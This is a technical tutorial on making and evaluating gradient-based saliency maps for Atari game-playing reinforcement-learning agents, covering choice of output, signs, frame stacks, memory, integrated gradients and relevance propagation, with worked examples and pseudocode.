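# Making and testing gradient-based saliency maps of Atari game-playing agents

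## What a saliency map of an Atari agent is meant to show

A saliency map of an Atari agent is an image that scores each pixel of a game screen by how much it matters to a chosen output of the agent's neural network. The games come from the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s. The agents learn to play by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with changes in the game score as the reward. "Agent" here means the trained network plus the rule that turns its output into joystick actions. A standard network for Breakout has about 1.7 million learned weights, and nobody can tell by reading them why the paddle moved left. Researchers make saliency maps to help explain such actions. A gradient-based map uses calculus to measure how strongly the output would respond to a slight change in each pixel. Much of the core work dates from 2016 to 2022.

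### From the screen to the joystick

In Breakout the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen and bounces a ball up at a wall of bricks. Each brick the ball hits disappears and earns points, and the player loses a turn when the ball gets past the paddle. The console draws the game at 210 by 160 pixels, using a palette of 128 colours, 60 times a second.

A full Atari screen holds more data than a network needs. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), which introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), converted each screen to grey, shrank it to 110 by 84 pixels and cropped it to an 84 by 84 square that roughly covers the playing area. Each input pixel therefore covers about two by two pixels of the original screen. A saliency map has the same resolution as the input, so anyone who wants to lay it over the original picture must first enlarge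 it.

A single screen shows where the ball is but not which way it is going, so the network receives the last four processed screens as one 84 by 84 by 4 block of numbers, called the frame stack. The agent picks an action only once every four screens, and the emulator repeats that action in between, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) specifies. The layers of the stack are therefore four screens apart, and the oldest is a fifth of a second older than the newest. In some games, objects flicker and can be missing from one screen but present on the next. *Paused Agent Replay Refresh* (2022) describes the usual remedy, which is to give each pixel the higher of its values on two successive screens.

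The stack then passes through three convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small grids of learned weights, called filters, across the image and records how strongly each patch matches each filter. The first layer has 32 filters of 8 by 8 pixels, the second has 64 filters of 4 by 4, and the third has 64 filters of 3 by 3. After each layer, the network sets negative values to zero. A layer of 512 units combines the results, and a last layer produces the output. The 2013 network was smaller. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the larger version, with the same layers, as its example of an Atari network.

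The network's output depends on the training method. A DQN outputs one Q-value for each action, which is the future reward it predicts if the agent takes that action now and then acts as usual, with later rewards counting for less. Breakout has four actions, so the network outputs four Q-values. The agent takes the action with the largest Q-value, apart from an occasional random move.

An actor-critic network has two outputs, called the actor and the critic, which share every layer except the last. The actor gives each action a raw score, or logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the agent samples its move from these. The critic outputs one number, the state value, which predicts future reward from the current situation. The best-known early example is A3C, which Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016) presented in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement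 Learning*. The later methods A2C and PPO train networks with the same two outputs. In all three, the advantage of an action is its Q-value minus the state value, which measures how much better or worse the action is than the agent's average choice in that situation.

### The derivative, and three families of maps

Suppose the chosen output is the Q-value for moving left, and pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1. If raising one pixel of the frame stack by 0.01 and leaving the other 28,223 unchanged raises the Q-value by 0.002, the derivative of the output with respect to that pixel is about 0.002/0.01, or 0.2. The derivative is negative if the Q-value falls and zero if it doesn't change. The exact derivative is the value this ratio approaches as the change in brightness approaches zero. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes weight adjustments during training, also computes the derivatives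 for all the pixels in a single backward pass through the network, so there is no need to test them one at a time.

The idea of drawing these derivatives as a picture came from image classification. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) took a network that classifies photographs and computed the derivative of one class score with respect to every pixel. They interpreted the pixels with the largest derivatives as those that need to change least to affect the score most. They also noted that a deep network is a highly non-linear function of its input, so the derivatives give a linear approximation that holds only near the given image.

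*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) divides saliency maps into three families, and maps of this kind form the first. The second family also works backwards from the output but replaces the rules of calculus with other rules for passing importance from layer to layer. Layer-wise relevance propagation, for example, divides the output's score among the units that fed into it, then divides each unit's share among the units below, until it reaches the pixels. The border between these two families is not fixed, and *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) counts several modified backward passes as gradient methods.

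The remaining family is perturbation methods, which cover or blur one region of the input at a time, rerun the network and record how much the output changes. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) did this for classifiers by blocking out parts of a photograph. These methods don't need access to the network's internals, but they require a run for every region, whereas a gradient map requires one forward and one backward pass in total.

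### The first maps of Atari agents

Wang, Schaul and colleagues brought gradient maps to Atari in 2015, two years after Simonyan and colleagues' paper. Their paper, *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes a network that estimates the state value and the advantages in separate branches. They drew one map per branch for the racing game Enduro, as a red tint over the grey screen. The maps were meant to illustrate the design, and the paper shows them for two moments of play.

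*Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Baram and Mannor, 2016) put the maps to more use. Zahavy and colleagues recorded 120,000 game states for each DQN they studied, in Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman, and built a viewer that showed the screen and saliency map for any state the user clicked. Maps from several games were bright on the score digits, which they took as evidence that the networks based their estimates partly on those pixels. In Breakout, a player who clears the first wall of bricks gets a second one, and only the score distinguishes the two. The maximum is 896 points, yet the best networks of the time stopped at around 450, roughly one wall. The bright digits are a good lead, but they don't establish that the networks used the score. Zahavy and colleagues proposed following this up by training an agent whose input lacks the score.

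Two years later Greydanus and colleagues, citing the "generally poor quality of Jacobian saliency", replaced the gradient with local blurring. (The Jacobian is the table of derivatives used to make a gradient map.) They explained that a gradient gives the pixel changes that would move the output fastest, and that a screen changed in that direction usually looks unlike anything the game could draw. Their agents differed slightly from the standard set-up, in that the network received one 80 by 80 screen at a time and tracked motion in an internal memory. In a blog post on the same work, Greydanus added that non-experts could learn little from the earlier plots. *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (2019) agreed that the blur-based maps are clearer than Jacobian maps, though they take a lot of computation.

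These complaints are about legibility. A speckled map is hard to read, but it may still accurately record a function that responds to scattered pixels. Huber and colleagues note that the field nonetheless moved towards perturbation in the years that followed. More recently, *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) returned to relevance propagation to measure how an agent's maps change during training.

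### Four questions a viewer may put to a map

A saliency map of a Breakout screen might be bright around a gap at the left end of the wall while the ball is rising towards that gap. A viewer might want any of four things from such a map.

One purpose of a saliency map is to show which pixels the agent's output is sensitive to on a given screen. A gradient measures this directly, for small changes in pixel values.

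The viewer may instead want to know which pixels produced the output, and the gradient can be misleading about this. In a network that only multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight and adds up the results, a black pixel has brightness zero and adds nothing to the total, however large its weight. But its derivative equals its weight, so a black pixel with a large weight appears bright on the map. The same can happen with the gap in the wall, which is black. The gradient can also understate what a pixel contributed. If the output has levelled off, dimming the ball slightly barely changes it, though removing the ball might change it a great deal. Measuring a pixel's contribution requires comparing the screen with a baseline, another screen on which that pixel is different, and the result depends on which baseline is used.

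Finding out which objects the agent uses in general requires maps from many moments of play and a rule for assigning pixels to the ball, the paddle and the bricks. Even then, the result describes only the moments sampled, and the screens when the agent has just started on a wall differ from those when it has nearly cleared it.

Most viewers want to know the agent's strategy. Strong Breakout agents often dig a tunnel through one side of the wall, so that the ball bounces above the bricks and scores many points safely. A bright gap on the map does not establish that the agent is aiming for the tunnel, because the same pixels are also the edge of the wall, a set of missing bricks and the place where the ball is about to arrive. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, make the general point that many concepts can correspond to one set of pixels, so a change in the network's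 output does not reveal which concept, if any, is responsible. The same problem arises in Seaquest, a game in which a submarine rescues divers and shoots at enemies. Zahavy and colleagues captioned one map as showing a diver that the network had noticed but "misunderstood as an enemy". The map can support the claim that the network noticed the diver, but the claim that it mistook the diver for an enemy rests on having watched the submarine open fire.

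### Faithful and plausible maps

Faithfulness is the degree to which a map reflects what the network's output depends on. Some authors, including Huber and colleagues, call it fidelity. It is usually contrasted with plausibility, the degree to which an explanation convinces a human. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) sets out this distinction for systems that process language, and it applies to games with little change. A Breakout map that is bright on the ball and the paddle is plausible, because a human player would watch them. If the network's output actually depends on the score digits, the map is unfaithful, and people are unlikely to question it because it looks plausible.

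Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to grade an explanation would not need one. Showing that users perform better with explanations is not a valid test either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the answer and would perform better, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a study in which agents' maps grew more like human visual attention during training, but by the same reasoning, this resemblance does not show that the maps are faithful.

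They also argue that it is more useful to ask how faithful a method is, for a given network and range of inputs, than whether it is faithful at all. Any explanation simpler than the network leaves something out, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails. For Atari, a map might be trustworthy in mid-rally but not on the screen after a lost ball.

Even a degree of faithfulness is hard to measure, because nobody has an independent account of how a trained agent works. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, describe this as the central obstacle for saliency maps in general, because a map can be plausible, confident and wrong, with no way to tell. They rebuilt the console in a form that allows gradients, and their version exactly matches the memory and screen of a reference emulator on 64 games. Explanation methods can therefore be tried out on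 a fully known mechanism. However, that mechanism only covers how joystick input produces the screen, and no one has fully decoded the network that reads the screen and chooses the joystick input.

### Why an agent is harder to explain than a classifier

If an image's label is "dog", one can check whether a classifier's saliency map is bright on the dog. Simonyan and colleagues did something close to this when they entered their maps in a contest for locating objects in photographs. An Atari screen has no such label, so nothing marks the pixels on which a move to the left ought to depend.

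Time adds to the difficulty. A classifier learns from the correct label for each image, but the reward for a joystick action may arrive thousands of steps later, as Mnih and colleagues noted when they introduced the DQN. The reason an action is good may therefore not be visible on the current screen. Actions also come in sequences, so a paddle movement can make sense only as preparation for the next three, and a map of one moment doesn't show this. Atrey and colleagues observe that researchers nonetheless use maps of agents to judge behaviour over many frames, which they don't expect of a classifier's map.

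A map of a Q-value is also ambiguous, because a Q-value is the sum of the state value (how good the situation is) and the advantage (how good the action is in that situation), and the two can differ enormously in size. In Seaquest, Wang and colleagues found that a network trained with a variant of DQN had an average state value of about 15, while the average gap between the best and second-best actions was roughly 0.04. A pixel can therefore be bright on the map because it affects the network's estimate of how well the game is going, even if it has no influence on which action the agent chooses.

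Their Enduro maps show how much the state-value and advantage maps can differ. The state-value map was bright on the score and along the road, especially at the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage map was nearly blank while the road ahead was clear, when steering made almost no difference, and became bright once a car was immediately in front.

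## Choosing an output and computing its gradient

A gradient map is the gradient of one number. A DQN for Breakout has four outputs and an actor-critic network has five, so anyone making a map must first pick one output or combine several. This choice can greatly change the map. The two Enduro maps that Wang and colleagues drew used the same network and the same screen, but they differ because one shows the gradient of the state value and the other shows the gradient of an advantage.

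### From the output to the picture

To make a map, run the trained network on a frame stack with its weights fixed. Choose a single number y from the outputs and backpropagate from y to the pixels. The result is the plain gradient:

g(i, j, t) = ∂y / ∂x(i, j, t)

Here x(i, j, t) is the brightness of the pixel in row i and column j of frame t. The gradient has the same shape as the input, 84 by 84 by 4, and its entries can be positive or negative. Turning the gradient into an image also requires deciding how to handle the signs and whether to merge the four frames.

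In pseudocode:

```
x   = frame_stack                     # 84 x 84 x 4, brightness 0 to 1
out = network(x)                      # one score per action
a   = the action to be explained

# choose ONE of these
y = log_softmax(out)[a]               # policy network: log-probability
y = out[a] - mean(out)                # Q-network: advantage
y = mean(out)                         # Q-network: state value

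g = gradient of y with respect to x   # 84 x 84 x 4, signed
display g[:, :, t] for each frame t
```

Close to the given stack x₀, these derivatives act as the weights in a linear approximation of the output:

y(x) ≈ y(x₀) + Σ g(i, j, t) · (x(i, j, t) − x₀(i, j, t))

For photographs, Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each derivative and, in colour images, kept the largest value across the channels at each pixel. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still defines a saliency map as the gradient of the class score. A frame stack enters the network the same way colour channels do, so code written for photographs will treat the four frames as colour channels unless someone changes it.

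The action to explain is normally the one the agent took, but two cases need care. A DQN agent occasionally moves at random, and a map cannot explain such a move because the network's outputs play no part in it. An agent with a policy network samples its action, so it sometimes takes one to which the network gave a low probability.

### Why a logit can mislead

For a policy network, the obvious choice of y is the logit of the chosen action. Atrey and colleagues describe the standard gradient map for agents as the derivatives of the logits with respect to a stack of images. The use of logits comes from image classification, where Simonyan and colleagues worked with the scores before the softmax. They explained this choice for a related task, generating an image that a network would score highly as, say, a dog. The probability of "dog" can rise because the scores of other classes fall, and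 they wanted the image to concentrate on dogs. They also tried using the probability, but the results looked worse.

An agent chooses one action over others, so explaining its choice includes explaining the other actions' scores. A logit has no meaning on its own, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the action probabilities unchanged. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that this amount can be any function of the input. Two networks can therefore assign identical action probabilities on every screen and still have entirely different logit saliency maps.

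*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this by altering an image classifier so that the logits depend strongly on the units at one corner of the last pooling layer, while the probabilities stay the same. This deliberate tampering doesn't show that ordinary training produces such networks, but ordinary training doesn't rule them out, since a loss computed from the probabilities does not depend on an amount added equally to all the logits. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods* leaves open why the logit gradients of trained classifiers look so orderly.

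The log-probability avoids the problem. Write z(a) for the logit of action a and π(a) for its probability. By the definition of the softmax,

log π(a) = z(a) − log Σₖ exp z(k)

where the sum runs over all the actions. The derivative of the last term is the sum of exp z(k) · ∇z(k), divided by the sum of exp z(k). Since exp z(k) divided by that total is π(k), the result is

∇ log π(a) = ∇z(a) − Σₖ π(k) ∇z(k)

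So the gradient of the log-probability is the gradient of the action's own logit minus the probability-weighted mean of all the logits' gradients. A term that every logit shares cancels out, because its gradient appears once in the gradient of the action's logit and, since the probabilities add up to 1, once in the mean.

### An example with three inputs

Take a much simplified version of Pong, in which the paddle can go up, go down or stay. The network receives three numbers instead of a screen: the height of the ball b, the height of the paddle p, and the brightness of the score s. Its logits are

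- up = 3b − 3p + 2s
- down = 3p − 3b + 2s
- stay = 2s

With b = 0.6, p = 0.4 and s = 1, the logits are 2.6, 1.4 and 2.0, and the probabilities are about 0.54, 0.16 and 0.30. The derivative of the "up" logit with respect to s is 2, so the score appears bright in a map of that logit. But s raises all three logits equally, so it cannot change the policy.

For the log-probability of "up", the weighted mean of the derivatives with respect to b is 0.54 × 3 + 0.16 × (−3) + 0.30 × 0, or about 1.13. Subtracting this from 3 gives a derivative of 1.87 with respect to b. The same calculation gives −1.87 for p and 2 − 2 = 0 for s. As a check, raising b from 0.60 to 0.61 increases the probability of "up" from 54.1% to 55.1%, while changing s does not affect it.

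The same three scores give a different gradient for each choice of y:

| Chosen output | b (ball) | p (paddle) | s (score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "up" | 3 | −3 | 2 |
| Probability of "up" | 1.01 | −1.01 | 0 |
| Log-probability of "up" | 1.87 | −1.87 | 0 |
| "Up" minus "stay" | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| "Up" minus "down" | 6 | −6 | 0 |
| Mean of the three scores | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| "Up" minus the mean | 3 | −3 | 0 |

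The action "stay" is a more extreme case. Its logit is 2s, so its map shows only the score, as if the agent kept still because of the digits. The log-probability of "stay", however, has derivatives of −1.13 for b, 1.13 for p and 0 for s. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) warns that gradients taken before and after the softmax can lead to "radically different conclusions" about the same input.

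The ball affects the choice to stay only by making "up" more attractive and "down" less so, and it is debatable whether that makes it a reason for staying. *Explain Your Move* (2019) proposes a perturbation method that would leave the ball out. In one of the paper's chess positions, the agent moves a bishop to b6. Removing the white knight on a4 lowers the Q-value of this move far more than it lowers the Q-values of other moves, so the knight counts as important. Removing the black pawn on c6 raises the expected reward of a different move, bishop to b4, so the pawn does not count. The log-probability does include effects on other actions. That seems right when the viewer wants to know why the agent stayed, because the agent would have been more likely to go up if the ball had been higher.

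The log-probability, however, levels off when the agent is nearly certain. With b = 0.9 and p = 0.1, the probability of "up" is 0.91, and the derivative of its log-probability with respect to b falls from 1.87 to 0.29. The ball is as important to the choice as before, but a map drawn on a fixed brightness scale would be much dimmer. The difference between two logits doesn't level off. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two actions' probabilities, and for "up" minus "stay" its derivative with respect to b is 3 in both situations. However, the user has to choose which alternative action to compare. The second most likely action is a natural choice, although it may change from one screen to the next.

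Greydanus and colleagues used logits rather than probabilities for their blur-based maps because the maps came out sharper, a reason that concerns legibility. Their saliency measure sums the squared changes in all the logits, so it also picks up changes that all the actions share. The notebook they published to compare these maps with Jacobian maps also combines all the logits when it computes the actor's gradient. It multiplies each logit's gradient by the logit and adds the results, which gives the gradient of half the sum of the squared logits. In the three-input example, this comes to 3.6 for b, −3.6 for p and 12 for s. The notebook then squares the gradients, which would make the game score about eleven times as bright as the ball. Some of the poor quality they saw in Jacobian maps may therefore be due to the output they chose.

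### Q-values, state value and advantage

The same calculation works for a DQN. Suppose the three scores in the example are Q-values. Their mean, 2s, stands for the state value and depends only on the game score. The Q-value of "up" minus the mean, 3b − 3p, is the advantage and depends only on the ball and the paddle. The Q-value of "up" is the sum of the state value and the advantage, so its gradient is the sum of their gradients.

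*Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) computed its pixel maps for Ms. Pac-Man from the Q-value of the best action, without separating it into state value and advantage. Such a map may largely reflect the state value, which in Seaquest was far larger than the gaps between actions. Huber and colleagues observed Q-values around 1 in some states and around 50 in others for a single Pac-Man agent, and they measured the Q-value and the advantage separately in their insertion tests. A large output can have a small gradient, so these figures don't prove that the state value dominates any particular map. Comparing a map of the Q-value with a map of the advantage can help check whether it does.

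The bright score digits that Zahavy and colleagues found can be read this way too. They said their maps show which pixels most affect the network's value prediction. A player can tell from the score whether a second wall of bricks is still to come, so the score may well affect the state value. A map of the advantage would be a more direct way to check whether the score also affects where the paddle goes.

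To calculate the advantage, one needs a definition of the state value, and the obvious one fails. If the agent always takes the action with the largest Q-value, the state value is that Q-value. The advantage of the chosen action is then zero on every screen, and its map is blank. In their dueling network, Wang and colleagues instead subtract the mean of the advantages A before adding the state value V:

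Q(a) = V + A(a) − mean of A over all actions

They preferred the mean to the maximum because it made training more stable. Averaging both sides over the actions shows that V is then the mean of the Q-values. An ordinary DQN has no separate branches, but the mean of its outputs can still serve as the state value, as in the pseudocode above.

For Enduro, Wang and colleagues took the absolute gradients of the state value V and of the advantage A for the action with the largest advantage. They put each map in the red channel of a colour image and the grey screen in the green and blue channels, which tinted the salient areas red.

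As printed, their formula for the advantage map does not subtract the mean. This creates the same problem as with logits, because the branch could add the same function of the screen to every advantage without changing the Q-values. The map was nearly blank on an empty road, which suggests that this shared part was small in that case. Subtracting the mean before computing the gradient would remove the doubt.

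Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, made the same comparison in Breakout. Their agent used a dueling network with a four-frame input, and they drew the maps with guided backpropagation, a variant of backpropagation that discards negative gradients. On the same screen, the advantage map was slightly stronger on the paddle, and the state-value map was stronger at the top of the wall, where the ball was about to break through. This fits the Enduro result, with the state value more sensitive to where points will come from and the advantage more sensitive to what the next move controls. But the contrast is weaker than in Enduro, and they judged it by eye from one screen.

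Rosynski and colleagues computed plain gradients for a Seaquest agent and found the advantage map somewhat brighter on the submarine and the state-value map brighter on the oxygen bar, although both maps were very noisy. The agent had never learned to surface for air, so a low oxygen bar meant that the game was about to end whatever it did next. It therefore makes sense that the bar shows up mainly in the state-value map.

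Separate maps also helped them find mistakes in their own code. One of their Seaquest agents was scoring 3,000 to 3,500 points, so its score did not suggest a fault. Maps of the two branches showed that the state-value branch had strong but chaotic gradients and that only the advantage branch had learned anything. They traced the problem to a wrongly connected layer and an error in the step that merges the branches.

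The separation is simpler for an actor-critic network, because the critic already outputs the state value. One backward pass starts from the critic's output and another starts from the log-probability of the action.

### What the sign means

Most published maps show absolute or squared gradients. Dropping the signs makes a map easier to draw because one colour is enough, but it also removes information. In the three-input example, the log-probability of "up" has derivatives of 1.87 for the ball and −1.87 for the paddle. Without the signs, the two are equally bright, and the viewer learns that both heights matter but not that the agent tends to go up when the ball is above the paddle. Squaring also makes a derivative that is twice as large look four times as bright.

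On a real screen, a positive derivative at a pixel means that making the pixel slightly brighter raises the output, not that the object there is good for the agent. If the output rises when a white ball on a black background moves up a little, the derivatives tend to be positive just above the ball and negative along its lower edge, because the move brightens the pixels above the ball and darkens those along the edge. Taking absolute values turns these derivatives into an outline around the ball and removes the information about direction.

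In some other methods, the sign does indicate whether an object is good or bad for the agent. *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* removes a whole object from the screen and counts it as "bad" if the Q-value then goes up. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied an agent that plays CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. They compared the activity in a hidden layer with a baseline of zero, and labelled positive contributions to the state value "good news" and negative ones "bad news". Coins usually made positive contributions and enemies negative ones.

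Even there, the signs were sometimes puzzling. The feature that detected buzzsaws, which kill the player, had a positive contribution at one position and a negative one right beside it. Hilton and colleagues suspected that this happens when features tend to occur together. Suppose coins and long walls both appear at the end of a level, where the predicted chance of success should rise by 2 percentage points. The network could add 1 point for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Its predictions would be about the same, but in the second case the wall would seem to lower the chance of success. It is therefore best to show positive and negative contributions in different colours, but to be cautious about interpreting the sign at any single position.

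### Four frames, one picture

The plain gradient of a frame stack consists of four maps, one for each screen in the stack. Rosynski and colleagues normally show only the map for the newest frame, whose bright spots line up with the objects on the current screen. But the network can tell which way the ball is going only by comparing frames, and this map doesn't show how the earlier frames affect the output.

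Suppose the example also includes the ball's height on the previous frame, b′, and the logit "up" has an additional term 2(b − b′), which is positive when the ball is rising. The derivative of this logit is now 5 with respect to b and −2 with respect to b′. A map of the newest frame contains only the 5, which isn't enough to tell whether the network responds to a high ball, a rising ball or both.

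Adding the signed gradients gives 5 − 2 = 3, which was the derivative before the output depended on motion. The two match because the sum over the frames is the response to an equal change in every frame, so it measures sensitivity to things that stand still. If an output depended only on the difference between two frames, the sum would be zero at every pixel and the map would be blank.

In real agents, gradients can have opposite signs in different frames. Rosynski and colleagues drew separate maps for the three older frames of their Breakout agent, again with guided backpropagation. In each map, the gradients were positive where the ball was in that frame and strongly negative around its current position. Across the stack, the newest frame had the most positive gradients and the oldest had the most negative. They concluded that superimposing or averaging the frames would make the gradients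 cancel. In their other agents, the sign depended on the position around an object, not on the age of the frame.

Taking the largest absolute value across the frames, as Simonyan and colleagues did with colours, prevents the cancellation. The resulting map shows every pixel that matters in at least one frame, but a moving ball may leave up to four spots, and the map does not show their order. Four signed maps side by side keep all the information. They can also expose faults in the set-up. Rosynski and colleagues noticed from their visualisations that they had been stacking the frames wrongly. Zahavy and colleagues note that a DQN uses black frames at the start of a game, until there are four screens to stack. The derivatives on those frames can be nonzero, so bright spots there do not correspond to anything the game has drawn.

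### Agents with memory

Some agents receive one screen at a time and carry information forward in a recurrent layer, usually an LSTM (long short-term memory), which keeps a list of numbers and updates it at each step from the new screen and the old list. Greydanus (2017) released trained Atari agents of this kind. Earlier screens affect such an agent's action through this list, but a saliency map of the current screen leaves them out.

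Much of the output's sensitivity can lie outside the current screen. Suppose the memory is a single number that halves at each step and then adds the new input, and the output equals the memory. The derivative of the output is 1 for the current input, 0.5 for the one before, then 0.25, 0.125 and so on. The derivatives for the earlier inputs add up to 1, so they account for half of the total sensitivity.

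The notebook that Greydanus and colleagues published takes the memory from the previous step as a fixed input and computes the gradient for the current frame alone. Their blur-based method has the same limit, because it blurs only the current frame. This matters for one of their best-known observations. As the ball approached their Pong agent's paddle, the map was bright on the paddle and almost nowhere else, not even on the ball. They inferred that the agent needed little information from each frame because the ball and the opponent move deterministically. But the agent could also have stored the ball's course in memory from earlier frames, and a map of the current frame is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

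They also ran a first test of the memory itself, shrinking its values by 1% instead of blurring pixels and measuring how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, the change was largest just before the ball hit the paddle, while in Space Invaders the pattern was unclear. They called the results preliminary, since the policy may be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. The test also gives only one number per step, so it shows when the memory matters but not which earlier pixels the memory depends on.

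One can find those pixels by continuing the backward pass through the memory into previous steps, as training does. This requires storing the intermediate results of every step involved and produces one map per past screen. Rosynski and colleagues did this for a recurrent Seaquest agent, mapping the screen nine steps back. They also followed the gradient through each layer of an A3C agent that would not learn and whose map was completely blank. They found that learning stopped at its bidirectional recurrent layers, which process a sequence both forwards and backwards. The agent began to learn once they replaced these with ordinary LSTM layers.

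Hilton and colleagues avoided the issue by giving their CoinRun agent no memory and a single screen as input, with its speed shown by two grey squares in one corner. One map therefore covers everything the network receives. Because the agent could not remember earlier screens, it sometimes ran into a buzzsaw that a passing enemy had briefly hidden.

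## Choosing a variant of the gradient

The plain gradient describes only the effect of small changes to the screen, so it can misrepresent how much a pixel contributes to the output. Suppose a network's only input is one pixel with brightness x, from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and its output is min(2x, 1). The output rises from 0 to 1 as the pixel goes from black to mid-grey, then stays at 1. The gradient for a white pixel is therefore 0, even though turning the pixel black would lower the output from 1 to 0. For a black pixel the gradient is 2, even though the pixel adds nothing to the output.

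Researchers have proposed many variants of the gradient, some to repair these faults and some to make the maps less noisy. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) sorts such methods by their mathematical assumptions and concludes that every method makes some. These assumptions matter a good deal for a game with a mostly black background.

### Gradient times input

The cheapest variant multiplies each derivative by the brightness of its pixel:

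x(i) · ∂y/∂x(i)

Multiplying the gradient by the input still takes only one backward pass. In a linear network, each pixel's product is exactly what that pixel adds to the output, but in a nonlinear network the products generally don't sum to the output. In the one-pixel example, the product is 0 for both a black pixel and a white pixel, though 0 is reasonable only for the black one.

On a Breakout screen, multiplying the gradient by the input removes all noise from the black background and leaves only the objects. This would happen with any network, even an untrained one, so a clean map of this kind is not evidence that the agent has learned to ignore the background.

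### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients deals with the white pixel by measuring the gradient at many brightness levels instead of one. The user picks a baseline x′, often a black screen, and fades from the baseline to the real screen x in a straight line. The attribution of pixel i is its total change in brightness times its average gradient along the way:

IG(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) · ∫₀¹ ∂y/∂x(i) dα, with the derivative taken at x′ + α(x − x′)

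In practice a sum over K steps replaces the integral:

```
total = 0
for k = 1 to K:
    xk    = x_base + (k - 0.5)/K * (x - x_base)
    total = total + gradient of y at xk
ig = (x - x_base) * total / K        # 84 x 84 x 4, signed
check that sum(ig) is close to y(x) - y(x_base)
```

For the white pixel and a black baseline, four steps give brightness levels of 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. The gradients there are 2, 2, 0 and 0, which average 1, so the attribution is 1. The last line of the code is a check, since the attributions should add up to the difference between the output on the real screen and the output on the baseline. If the two sides differ noticeably, K is too small.

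| Method | White pixel (x = 1) | Black pixel (x = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, white baseline | 0 | −1 |

Sarpong and Commey give 20 to 300 as the usual number of steps, and each step needs a forward and a backward pass. An agent that acts 15 times a second makes 900 decisions a minute, so mapping one minute of play with 50 steps per decision takes 45,000 forward passes and 45,000 backward passes.

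The baseline also affects how credit is divided between objects. Sarpong and Commey use an output that is the product of two inputs, both equal to 1. Suppose the inputs represent the ball and the paddle, so the output is 1 only when both are present. If the baseline is a screen with neither object, each gets a credit of 1/2. If the baseline already contains the ball, the paddle gets 1 and the ball gets 0. Both attributions are correct, but they explain the output relative to different baselines.

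Fading the screen in from black makes the map less faithful. Halfway through the fade, the network receives a Breakout screen at half brightness, which never appears in the game. Training did not determine how the network responds to such screens, yet their gradients count as much as the real screen's gradient.

### The gap in the wall

The attribution formula multiplies by x(i) − x′(i), so a pixel that has the same brightness in the screen and the baseline always gets an attribution of 0. This is a serious problem in Breakout, where the ball leaves black pixels behind when it knocks out a brick. If the baseline is black too, those pixels get no attribution, however much the gap affects the agent. A tunnel at the side of the wall, perhaps the most interesting thing on the screen, will be dark in every map made with a black baseline.

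Suppose an output equals 1 − w, where w is the brightness at the position of one brick. When the brick is missing, w is 0, which is the only reason the output is as high as 1. Integrated gradients with a black baseline nevertheless assigns that position an attribution of 0. With a baseline in which the brick is present (w = 1), the attribution is (0 − 1) · (−1) = 1.

A viewer interested in the tunnel can restore the wall on the same screen and use the result as the baseline. Pixels outside the gap then get 0, and the pixels in the gap share the whole change in output that the missing bricks cause. The viewer has to restore the bricks in all four frames of the stack. If the score digits stay as they are, the baseline shows a full wall and a score that the player could only have earned by breaking it, and the network may respond to that mismatch.

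Other baselines can give credit to black pixels. One is the average of many recorded screens, in which the upper bricks are fairly bright and the ball is a faint smear. Another option is to use randomly chosen recorded screens as baselines and average the resulting maps, so that a black pixel gets credit to the extent that it is usually not black. A blurred copy of the current screen works less well, because a slight blur leaves the middle of a wide gap black.

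Gradient times input has the same problem, because a pixel with the value zero always gets a product of zero. The preprocessing determines which pixels have that value. If the code subtracts an average brightness from each screen before passing it to the network, zero represents a shade of grey, and black pixels can appear on the map.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, passes shares of the output down from layer to layer, and its variants differ in how they divide the shares. Huber, Schiller and André (2019), in *Enhancing explainability of deep reinforcement learning through selective layer-wise relevance propagation*, applied it to Atari agents with a rule called z⁺:

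R(j) = Σₖ [ (a(j) w(j,k))⁺ / Σᵢ (a(i) w(i,k))⁺ ] · R(k)

Here R is a unit's relevance, a(j) is the activation of unit j, w(j,k) is the weight from j to unit k in the layer above, and ⁺ replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose unit k has a relevance of 3, and its three inputs contributed 4, 2 and −3 to it. The positive contributions add up to 6, so the first input receives 4/6 of the relevance, which is 2. The second receives 1 and the third receives nothing.

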